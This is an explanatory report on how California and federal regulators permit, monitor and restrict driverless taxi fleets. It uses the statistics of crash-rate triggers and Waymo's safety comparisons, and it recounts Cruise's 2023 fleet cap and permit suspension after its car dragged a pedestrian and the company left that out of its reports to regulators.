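A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies because the state already regulated cars and passenger carriers separately. The DMV regulates the driving technology under the Vehicle Code. The Public Utilities Commission regulates businesses that carry passengers for payment, under a law that long predates driverless cars. The commission would not consider a driverless service until the company had a DMV deployment permit and had run at least one representative vehicle on California's roads for 30 days.

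On June 2, 2022, the commission approved the state's first paid driverless service. California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) describes the terms:

- **Hours:** 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- **Area:** selected surface streets in San Francisco, excluding the dense downtown core
- **Speed:** no more than 30 mph
- **Rail:** no active railway crossings and no lanes with light rail
- **Fleet:** up to 30 cars, as proposed by Cruise

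Cruise could not operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*. The limits followed the operational design domain that Cruise had proposed and the DMV had approved, so they reflected what the company thought its cars could do. In February, the California Public Utilities Commission (2022) had issued both companies permits for paid service with safety drivers. Waymo's allowed service at any hour and at speeds of up to 65 mph, while Cruise's already limited it to nighttime and 30 mph.

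The commission relied on the limits because it could not measure the risk. Vehicles in its pilot programs had covered fewer than 2 million miles in passenger service, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that. San Francisco had objected that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to pick people up, which leaves passengers to walk among moving vehicles and bicycles. The commission agreed that this was a hazard but had no data on how often it led to harm, and collision records do not include near misses. At night there would at least be less traffic around the stopped cars.

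To change its hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions, Cruise had to update its safety plan and get approval from the commission's staff. Cruise and several of its supporters opposed this requirement. San Francisco, Sacramento and the transportation departments of Oakland and Los Angeles wanted it to cover any expansion beyond 30 cars as well. The commission acknowledged that scale could affect safety, but its existing rules did not require approval for additional vehicles, and it settled for Cruise's promise to discuss operational changes with staff. Fleet size was therefore the loosest of the limits, and fourteen months later the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet.

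The cities also pointed out that police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Tickets are an ordinary early sign of bad driving, and without them a regulator depends more on crashes and complaints. The commission replied that the Vehicle Code was the DMV's responsibility, but said it would collect data on encounters with the police.

The commission formally had more flexible powers than the DMV. It may "modify, suspend, or revoke" the authorizations it grants, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145*, but those authorizations concern passenger service. A company that lost one could still send empty cars through the same streets under its DMV permits, so the commission could not use its explicit intermediate power to protect other road users from the cars.

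### What disengagement reports counted

For testing, California relied heavily on a yearly count of disengagements. A disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over. In 2013 NHTSA had encouraged states to collect data on crashes and on occasions when a system prompted its driver to take control. California went further by including takeovers that the driver initiated. Journalists and investors commonly divided the miles by the count:

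miles per disengagement = autonomous miles driven ÷ disengagements

A company could improve this figure by changing where it drove. Suppose its software needs one takeover every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and one every 1,000 miles downtown. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it reports 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If it drives 90,000 miles in the suburbs and 10,000 downtown with the same software, it reports 19, or one every 5,263 miles, almost triple the earlier figure.

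A company could also change the count by changing its instructions to drivers. A cautious driver takes over early and adds to the count, while one told to wait may let a dangerous situation develop. The NRC had a similar worry about counting manual shutdowns, but it is clear whether a reactor has scrammed, while deciding whether safety "required" a takeover involves judgment. Some companies made that judgment afterward by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

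Small samples made comparisons even less reliable. Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles in California in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo's 13,219. Baidu's 2019 figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, whereas Waymo had driven 1.45 million. Miles in other states and countries did not count, so a company could also do its more difficult testing elsewhere.

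The reports had two further defects as a trigger for restrictions. They were annual, so the DMV might not learn of an event early in the reporting year until 13 months later. They were also required only for testing. Once a company began commercial service to the public under a deployment permit, the 2018 rules no longer required it to send the DMV disengagement reports, or even crash reports, for that service, although companies continued to report crashes.

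California abolished the reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and that this "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old definition was narrower than that, which suggests that even the department and the companies had not settled what to count. Industry had lobbied for the change, but the reports' weaknesses were real. The replacement reports cover system failures, hard braking and immobilizations, among other things.

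### Federal crash reports

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not license the vehicles before they go on sale. The agency relies on recalls for defects found later. It needs to know about crashes to find these defects, and until 2021 it depended largely on complaints, police records and the news for that information.

In June 2021 NHTSA used its investigative powers under the federal vehicle safety act to issue Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The original order gave companies one day after learning of a crash to report it if someone had died or gone to hospital, an air bag had deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies reported less serious crashes of automated driving systems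 monthly.

Pony.ai's case was an early test of compliance. The company first reported its October 28 crash on November 12 and sent three more reports by December 15. In March 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the reports were timely and accurate, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022). A first report after fifteen days would be far too late under the one-day rule but within the monthly deadline, so whether it was on time depended partly on how serious the crash was.

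NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The last amendment, in force since June 2025, made the largest cuts. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report minor crashes of automated driving systems with property damage of $1,000 or less, or crashes of driver-assistance systems only because a vehicle was towed away. Dropping trivial collisions makes the data easier to read. But the longer deadline makes it harder for a state regulator to decide within days whether to keep a fleet running, unless the state has its own source of information. California's 2026 rules require companies with any type of permit to send their crash reports to the DMV, and to keep doing so in the federal format even if the federal government abolishes the order.

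Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. That total excludes incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking a fire engine. NHTSA's order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, so the total alone cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

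## 2016 to 2026: how much driving it takes to show that a fleet is dangerous

Even with full mileage data, a regulator can learn little from a crash rate until a fleet has driven a very long way. In 2016, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and about 1.3 million test miles. American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

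The calculation is short. If a fleet's true rate is F deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn). That chance falls to 5% when Fn reaches about 3. So after n miles with no events:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Dividing 3 by 275 million gives 1.09 per 100 million. Americans reported injuries at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same rule gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries.

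The rule assumes no deaths. After one death the 3 becomes 4.7, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. After two it becomes 6.3, and the distance rises to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than human drivers' would take far more driving, about 11 billion miles. They considered even this optimistic because it treats the human rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, and nobody knows exactly how many injuries and crashes go unreported.

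Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in the RAND study. The company still considers this too few miles to compare fatalities separately. Across all companies, NHTSA had received reports of two deaths since 2021, according to the California State Assembly.

### A test for a doubled rate

Kalra and Paddock asked how to prove a system safe before its release. Once a fleet is on the road, a regulator needs to notice quickly if it becomes dangerous. Checking the crash rate every week with an ordinary 5% significance test would work poorly, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every event.

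Suppose the normal rate is r events per mile and the regulator wants to detect a rate of 2r. If events occur independently, the probability of k events in n miles is proportional to (rn)^k × e^(−rn) at the normal rate and to (2rn)^k × e^(−2rn) at the doubled rate. Dividing the second by the first leaves 2^k × e^(−rn). The logarithm of this ratio is a running score:

score = k ln 2 − rn

Each event adds 0.69 to the score, and each mile without one subtracts a little. The regulator restricts the fleet when the score rises above ln 19, or 2.94, and concludes that the fleet is normal when the score falls below −2.94. The number 19 is 95% divided by 5%. With these thresholds, the chance of restricting a normal fleet and the chance of clearing one whose rate has doubled are each limited to about 5%.

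For example, if the normal rate is 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet should have four in 5 million miles. Eight crashes over that distance give a score of 1.5, which is too low for a conclusion even though the observed rate is double the normal one. Ten crashes give a score of 2.93, just under the threshold, and eleven give 3.6, which is above it.

The same formula gives the average distance driven before the test ends. If the rate has doubled, events arrive at 2r per mile and the score climbs by an average of (2 ln 2 − 1)r, or 0.386r, per mile. The score ends at 2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, which averages 2.65. Dividing that by 0.386r gives an expected distance of about 6.9 ÷ r. The true figure is slightly higher, because the score moves up in jumps and usually overshoots the line.

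If a normal fleet has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles (both rates are illustrative), the regulator would wait for about 8.6 million miles of driving when counting injury crashes, and about 570 million when counting deaths. In both cases the dangerous fleet would have had about 14 of the events being counted by then, compared with 7 for a normal fleet, and 14 deaths are plainly too many to wait for.

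A single crash also cannot trigger the test. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would have added only 0.69 to the score, and even four deaths on a fleet's first day would score at most 2.77, which is below the threshold. A numerical trigger therefore has to be paired with the power to act on a finding about one event.

Better statistics can't remove much of this delay. Notes from the University of Oxford describe Wald's test as optimal, because no other sequential test with equally small error probabilities needs fewer observations on average. The regulator can shorten the wait only by counting a more frequent event, accepting more errors or looking for a larger change. A fivefold rise in injury crashes would take about a million miles to detect, while a rise of 50% would take about 30 million.

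How long this takes depends on how much the fleet drives. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the company drove roughly 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, Waymo would drive 8.6 million miles in a little over two weeks and 570 million in almost three years. A new company with 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need nearly five years to drive 8.6 million miles. A crash-rate trigger is therefore slowest for small new fleets, which regulators know least about.

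### The price of avoiding false alarms

An operator that could lose half its fleet will want a very low chance of a false alarm. The table keeps the chance of missing a doubled rate at 5% and varies the chance of a false alarm.

| Chance of acting against a normal fleet | Score needed to act | Average wait, injury crashes (0.8 per million miles) | Average wait, deaths (1.2 per 100 million miles) |
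|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 4.3 million miles | 290 million miles |
| 5% | 2.94 | 8.6 million miles | 570 million miles |
| 1% | 4.55 | 13.5 million miles | 900 million miles |

Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 20% to 1% triples the wait, and the public is exposed to the doubled risk throughout. How much certainty a regulator should demand depends on what it will do with the result. A wrongly triggered request for data takes a company a few days of work, so a 20% error rate may be tolerable, but a wrongly triggered fleet cap is much more expensive. The NRC could accept White indicators that arose by chance because they usually led only to an extra inspection.

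These percentages apply to a single test, but a regulator has to keep monitoring the fleet, so it has to reset the score to zero each time the fleet passes. Otherwise, a good record would hide a later decline. After 100 million normal miles, the injury score would average about −25, and a fleet whose injury rate then doubled could drive almost 90 million miles before the score reached 2.94. With resets and the 5% limit, a normal fleet takes about 10.8 million miles to pass and one test in 20 ends in a false alarm, so false alarms would come roughly every 216 million miles, or about once a year for a fleet of Waymo's size. With the 1% limit, they would come about once every six years.

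Such monitoring is practical. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a variant of Wald's test on weekly health records to look for side effects of new vaccines.

### Waymo's record

According to Waymo's published comparison, through June 2026 its driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. That works out to about 180 injury crashes instead of the 1,020 expected of human drivers, and about three serious ones instead of 58.

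| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. San Francisco has a better percentage than Los Angeles mainly because its benchmark is so high, so the percentages depend heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark.

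The company starts from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Finally, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

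The method comes from papers by Waymo researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is about three crashes, compared with 20 at the human rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but three crashes are too few to measure it precisely. The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

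Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that found its vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general vehicle population. The reduction was 90% compared with only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having newer cars explains little of the advantage.

### An outside check and the disputed benchmark

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, setting aside the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Of 736 crashes, 159 met or possibly met that test, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's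 rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin its overall rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The IIHS study supports Waymo's main claim but uses a much lower benchmark. It puts the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The study covers the whole urbanized area, without giving extra weight to the dense center or adding anything for unreported crashes. The two comparisons also cover different years. Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate in both, by 76% in one and 90% in the other. But if a regulator capped a fleet at, say, half the human rate, the limit would be about five times as high under Waymo's benchmark as under the study's.

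Under-reporting by human drivers has only a modest effect on the comparison. If people reported every injury crash, Waymo's benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes in which an airbag deploys, which are harder to overlook, and the reduction in those is also 82%.

Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people were there to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect across all operators. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. For driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figures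 show a similar reduction. That is a good answer on crash frequency, but it doesn't show how safe a passenger is once a crash happens.

The mix of roads is harder to correct for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and no one has data on how many miles people drive on roads with each speed limit. Waymo's data exclude freeways because it has driven too few miles on them, so its 82% figure does not cover the roads that California closed to it in November 2026. Quartz notes analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore gives much weaker support for expanding to new roads than for driving on those already mapped.

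There is also disagreement about which drivers to compare the cars with. The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but caution that a rate below the benchmark does not make a fleet safe. Sober professional drivers would be a stricter standard, but Waymo argues that no public data cover taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. An early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), made a narrower comparison in San Francisco, using figures for Uber drivers and for a set of ride-hailing trips that Cruise had published. It reports that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. For driverless cars, it had only about a million miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise.

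### Who holds the data

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and other companies do not publish theirs. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. A sequential test needs up-to-date data on both crashes and miles, so one that could give a result after two weeks of driving is of little use if the mileage arrives months later.

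California's 2026 rules require companies to report total miles for testing and commercial service. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA (2025), had asked for mileage by county and large city, so that the DMV could identify a local problem and restrict the company only there. The argument is sound because Waymo's two California areas make up about 55% of its miles, and a fault in one of them could go unnoticed in a statewide average.

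Operators also write the crash narratives. Jang used a language model to classify them and compared the results with the data fields in the same reports. The fields showed 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them from the narratives. In about 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative didn't mention the airbag, so the model classified the crash as too minor to report. A regulator that relies on the narratives will tend to underestimate both severity and the car's part in the crash.

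A trigger for restrictions based on towing would partly measure how a company recovers its cars. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. Most of the automated cars were stationary when someone else hit them, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies also tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after a light knock.

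### New software and old miles

Waymo pools its miles across all software and hardware releases because dividing the record into smaller parts would make the estimate for each part less certain. The company relies on its own tests to decide whether a new release is ready.

However, a sudden rise in risk is hard to see in a pooled record. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and the fleet drove 10 million miles with it. That would add about 13 crashes to the existing 180, raising the pooled rate only to 0.69, and the published reduction would still round to 82%. A sequential test that began with the new release would, on average, be close to a conclusion after those 10 million miles.

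If the count restarted with each release and Waymo replaced its software every two weeks, many tests would end before they produced a result, and a smaller company would never finish one. A regulator could restart the count only after major updates, but it would have to rely on the operator to know what had changed.

The choice of normal rate, r, matters just as much. If r is the human benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate could rise more than fivefold before reaching it. To detect deterioration, the regulator has to compare a fleet with its own past, which also avoids the dispute over the human benchmark. But a fleet could then set off the alarm while its injury rate was still 64% below that of human drivers.

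### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang's study also works without mileage data, by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. The main comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. These shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

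Rear-end crashes allow a stronger inference because each one normally has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. If how often a fleet is struck depends mostly on how much it drives, that count can stand in for its mileage. For human drivers, the ratio of striking to being struck is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or roughly one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

The method fails if the cars are struck more often because they brake abruptly, since that would make the ratio look better. Teoh and colleagues had mileage data for Waymo, so they could check this. Its cars were struck from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's own data also show fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48% below the benchmark. That is a smaller reduction than the 96% for injury crashes between vehicles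 at intersections, and front-to-rear crashes made up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

### Faster indicators

Hard braking, traffic violations and near misses happen far more often than injuries. For a hypothetical fleet that normally brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, the sequential test would detect a doubling after about 6,900 miles, which 50 cars could drive in less than two days. But the test would show only that hard braking had doubled, and there is little evidence on whether injuries would follow. TRL, a British transport research company, recommends that regulators use such leading indicators alongside collision rates because they produce much larger datasets, but adds that their correlation with increased risk has yet to be established.

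California's 2026 rules require a company to report a braking event if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) and decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. The requirement applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must report where the event happened, what kind of object the car reacted to and how much speed the car lost.

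Hard braking is plausibly linked to harm. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and that other vehicles had run into them, and it closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. But hard braking also prevents crashes, so a low count can be a bad sign, as it would have been with Uber's one-second delay. Reports of what the car braked for help to distinguish necessary braking, such as for a child, from braking for a shadow. A company could also lower its count by making its cars brake just below the threshold, which would benefit no one.

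Traffic violations have a clearer meaning, but the number recorded depends on enforcement. Since January 2026, California police have been able to send notices of a driverless car's violations to its manufacturer. SFMTA had warned that the draft form was harder to use than an ordinary ticket, which could discourage officers from filing it. It had also asked that citations from automatic cameras be sent to the DMV. A rise in notices might therefore be due to worse driving, more patrols or a simpler form.

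Near misses are the evidence closest to actual harm. A car's sensors can record how near it came to a collision, and researchers have tried to extrapolate the expected number of crashes from the closest encounters. Their estimates depend heavily on how they measure closeness, for example by the time left before impact or by the braking needed to avoid it.

The NRC had to rely on models to link scrams to core damage, but road crashes are common enough to allow a more direct check. With about 180 injury crashes, Waymo could test whether the software releases or districts with more hard braking went on to have more injuries. California's regulators could not repeat that test for Waymo's commercial service, because companies must report hard braking only for vehicles under a testing permit.

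## 2023 to 2024: Cruise loses half its fleet, then its permit

San Francisco first opposed a rapid expansion of Cruise's service because of stalled cars, which do not appear in crash statistics. In late May 2022, managers in the city's emergency department began noticing 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. That December, Cruise asked the Public Utilities Commission to let it expand from 30 cars on a limited night service to paid rides across the whole city at any hour. It planned to start with 100 cars and add more as it saw fit. City officials objected in January 2023. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) lists 92 separate incidents from the last seven months of 2022, most involving Cruise.

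### Complaints without a mileage figure

The harm from a stalled car depends on what it blocks. On September 23, 2022, five Cruise cars stopped together on Mission Street, two in the bus lane and one across the center line, and delayed a bus with 45 riders for at least 13 minutes. A week later, a Cruise car nearly collided with a light rail train carrying 140 people, then blocked the tracks in both directions for seven minutes. Cruise cars also interfered with firefighters. In June 2022, one drove over a fire hose in use, and in January 2023, firefighters had to break another's front window to keep it off their hoses.

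The city knew its count was too low. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) explained that most reports came late at night, when few people were on the street to notice a stalled car, and that many people who did notice one would not think to call 911. The companies did not have to report these stops to the city or the commission, and they had redacted their mileage from public filings. The city therefore couldn't turn its count into a rate, or tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints because its cars performed better or because they drove less.

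Relying on 911 calls also skews the data on where incidents happened. Of the 92 incidents, 88% were on streets with public transit, and 70% were on the small share of streets where most severe crashes happen. A stalled car does the most damage on those streets, but they also have the most witnesses, so a car that stopped on a quiet residential street at 3 a.m. was much less likely to be recorded.

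San Francisco asked the commission to require measurements of unplanned stops and total minutes of blocked lane, both per driverless mile. It also proposed that fleets grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and 400 cars, with each step depending on performance. Companies would have had to stay out of the downtown core and off the streets in weekday rush hours until they had operated for several months without significant disruption.

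By August 7, 2023, the city had almost 600 reports about both companies' cars, including bad driving as well as stops. *CPUC Status Conference*, a presentation by the fire chief and other city officials, counts about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). Cruise disclosed at the same meeting that its staff had gone out to retrieve a car 177 times, with an average response time of 14 minutes (San Francisco, 2023). Cruise's figure is not comparable to the city's total because it covers only Cruise cars that needed a person to move them.

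Immobilizations were common enough to monitor with a numerical trigger, but only Cruise had the data. The company said that month that it had driven more than 3 million autonomous miles in the city, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. If the 177 retrievals were spread over 3 million miles, there was one about every 17,000 miles, or more often if they fell within a shorter period. At that rate, Wald's sequential test would detect a doubling after an average of about 120,000 miles, or 12 days for 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day.

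### The commission votes for expansion

On August 10 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, Fortune reported. Cruise could already offer these rides for free, according to the commission's press release, CPUC (2023). Being able to charge gave it a reason to run many more cars. Its chief executive had told investors in July that the fleet, then 390 cars, would grow several times over within six months.

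The California Public Utilities Commission agreed that blocked lanes and intrusions into fire scenes were hazards, but it set no limit on fleet size, hours or area. It considered the cars' technical ability the DMV's responsibility, and its own rules did not make approval depend on past performance. It called the city's incident reports "anecdotes" that could not justify a different decision.

The city had also calculated an injury crash rate for Cruise, but the commission rejected it. The city based the rate on four crashes in an estimated 790,000 miles and compared it with a national average that covered all kinds of roads. Three of the four Cruise cars had a safety driver, and in three of the crashes another vehicle had hit the Cruise car from behind.

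The commission was right about the statistics. Four crashes were too few to establish whether Cruise was more dangerous than human drivers or as safe. Its true rate of such crashes could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo's later estimate for human drivers in San Francisco, 6.71, falls inside that range, and the insurance institute's estimate, 1.27, is just below it.

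The commission also had little evidence that the cars were safe. Its decision cited five collisions, none with injuries, under Cruise's permit for paid driverless service. An appendix describes a driverless crash in June 2022 after which people in both vehicles received medical treatment. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, conceded that the commission did "not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. This uncertainty favored Cruise because the commission's rules required it only to submit a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan.

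### Half the fleet

The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stopped on three streets in North Beach, where many streets are narrow. Cruise said a music festival more than four miles away had overloaded the connection between the cars and their remote advisors. On August 16 the city asked the commission to suspend its approval while it considered an appeal.

At about 10 p.m. on August 17, a fire engine with its lights and siren on hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light with a passenger inside. The engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. Cruise said buildings had hidden the engine until the last moment, and its car had recognized the siren and braked but could not avoid the crash. KQED reported that another Cruise car collided with a vehicle elsewhere in the city that night.

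The DMV asked Cruise the next day to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The department had to ask because it had no formal power milder than suspension, but asking was also faster. The DMV did not have to prove a violation or establish who was at fault in the crash, which was far from clear, so the limit took effect during the investigation.

The DMV set the limits of 50 cars by day and 150 by night by halving Cruise's existing fleet. *GM Cruise To Slash The Number Of Robotaxis By 50%* (Symon, 2023) reports that Cruise had been running 100 cars by day and 300 by night. No published risk calculation behind the 50% is known. The night limit was higher because Cruise already ran more cars at night, not because of a separate judgment about how many cars the streets could handle.

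The cap was looser than the city's January proposal. It allowed more cars at night than the 100 San Francisco had wanted to start with, and 50 could still drive downtown in rush hour. It reduced the number of cars that one network failure could strand, which was relevant after North Beach, but it did not require Cruise to improve how its cars responded to sirens or fire scenes. It also did not require Cruise to report stalled cars, so the city could not check whether blockages had also fallen by half.

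### The crash of October 2

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. She had entered the crosswalk against the signal, but police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). She survived with serious injuries.

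Pulling over is normally a safety measure that gets a car out of traffic after a problem. Here the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and did not recognize that a person was underneath. It could have moved the car as much as 100 feet. According to the programmer Dan Luu's published notes on the later investigation, the car stopped sooner because the system interpreted a difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor.

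The cap had been in force for 45 days. With fewer cars on the road, one was less likely to meet this situation on a given night, but every remaining car had the same fault. Cruise later estimated that, before it changed the software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then, its cars had driven just over 5 million driverless miles. The estimate implies a 5% to 40% chance of at least one such crash over that distance.

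A fault this rare would not have shown up in a crash rate or a count of stalled cars. A regulator was more likely to find it by asking in advance how the car would behave with someone trapped beneath it. A trigger based on blocked lanes could even have worked against safety, because the car should have stayed in the lane until help arrived. There is no evidence that the city's complaints influenced how Cruise programmed the maneuver. But a regulator that counts minutes of obstruction needs to exclude cars that stop after hitting someone, or it will give companies a reason to move those cars.

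### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer mentioned the car's second movement in an internal message at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. By that morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. For their meetings with officials, they planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer whatever questions came up. Luu's timeline gives four meetings that day:

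| Time | Officials | Video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Full version, with connection problems | None |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full version, with freezes and blackouts | None |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | None |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation agency, police and fire departments | Full version, several times, without problems | Yes, when officials asked |

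Cruise employees said they had also played the full video for the DMV, over a poor connection. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. A forensic review of Cruise's computers could not determine which video the company had shown. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

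Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but the crash report it filed an hour later left out the dragging, and so did an updated report on October 11. A bad connection doesn't explain these omissions. Nobody had told the paralegal who prepared the update to add the dragging. Earlier on October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering staff had asked whether to take the fleet off the road, and the chief executive and chief operating officer had said no.

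### Suspension, on two kinds of ground

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing and sent the company a form for requesting reinstatement. Some later summaries incorrectly describe the suspension as a revocation. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV. Under the Public Utilities Commission's rules, the suspension of the deployment permit also automatically suspended Cruise's paid driverless service.

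The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit after finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the testing permit, reasoning that the test cars might also respond unsafely when a pedestrian was involved and that Cruise's omission itself created an unreasonable risk (California DMV, 2023). Cruise could request a hearing on either order, but a request would not pause the suspension. To end a suspension, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies".

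The timing suggests that disclosure was a major factor in the DMV's decision. The department received the full video on October 13 and acted 11 days later. In the meantime, Cruise's cars had the same fault and could still carry passengers, so the department had reason to act sooner if the danger from the maneuver was its only concern. But it may have needed the time to study the footage and question the company, which it did on October 16.

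Cruise could have agreed to a narrower restriction to deal with the maneuver, such as keeping cars still after a collision until a person had checked the scene. But the DMV would have depended on Cruise to report whether the measure was working. Most graduated restrictions rely on the operator's own data, so withholding information about one crash undermines the case for any step short of suspension. The DMV made a similar point in its orders, writing that the omission had hindered its ability to evaluate the cars promptly.

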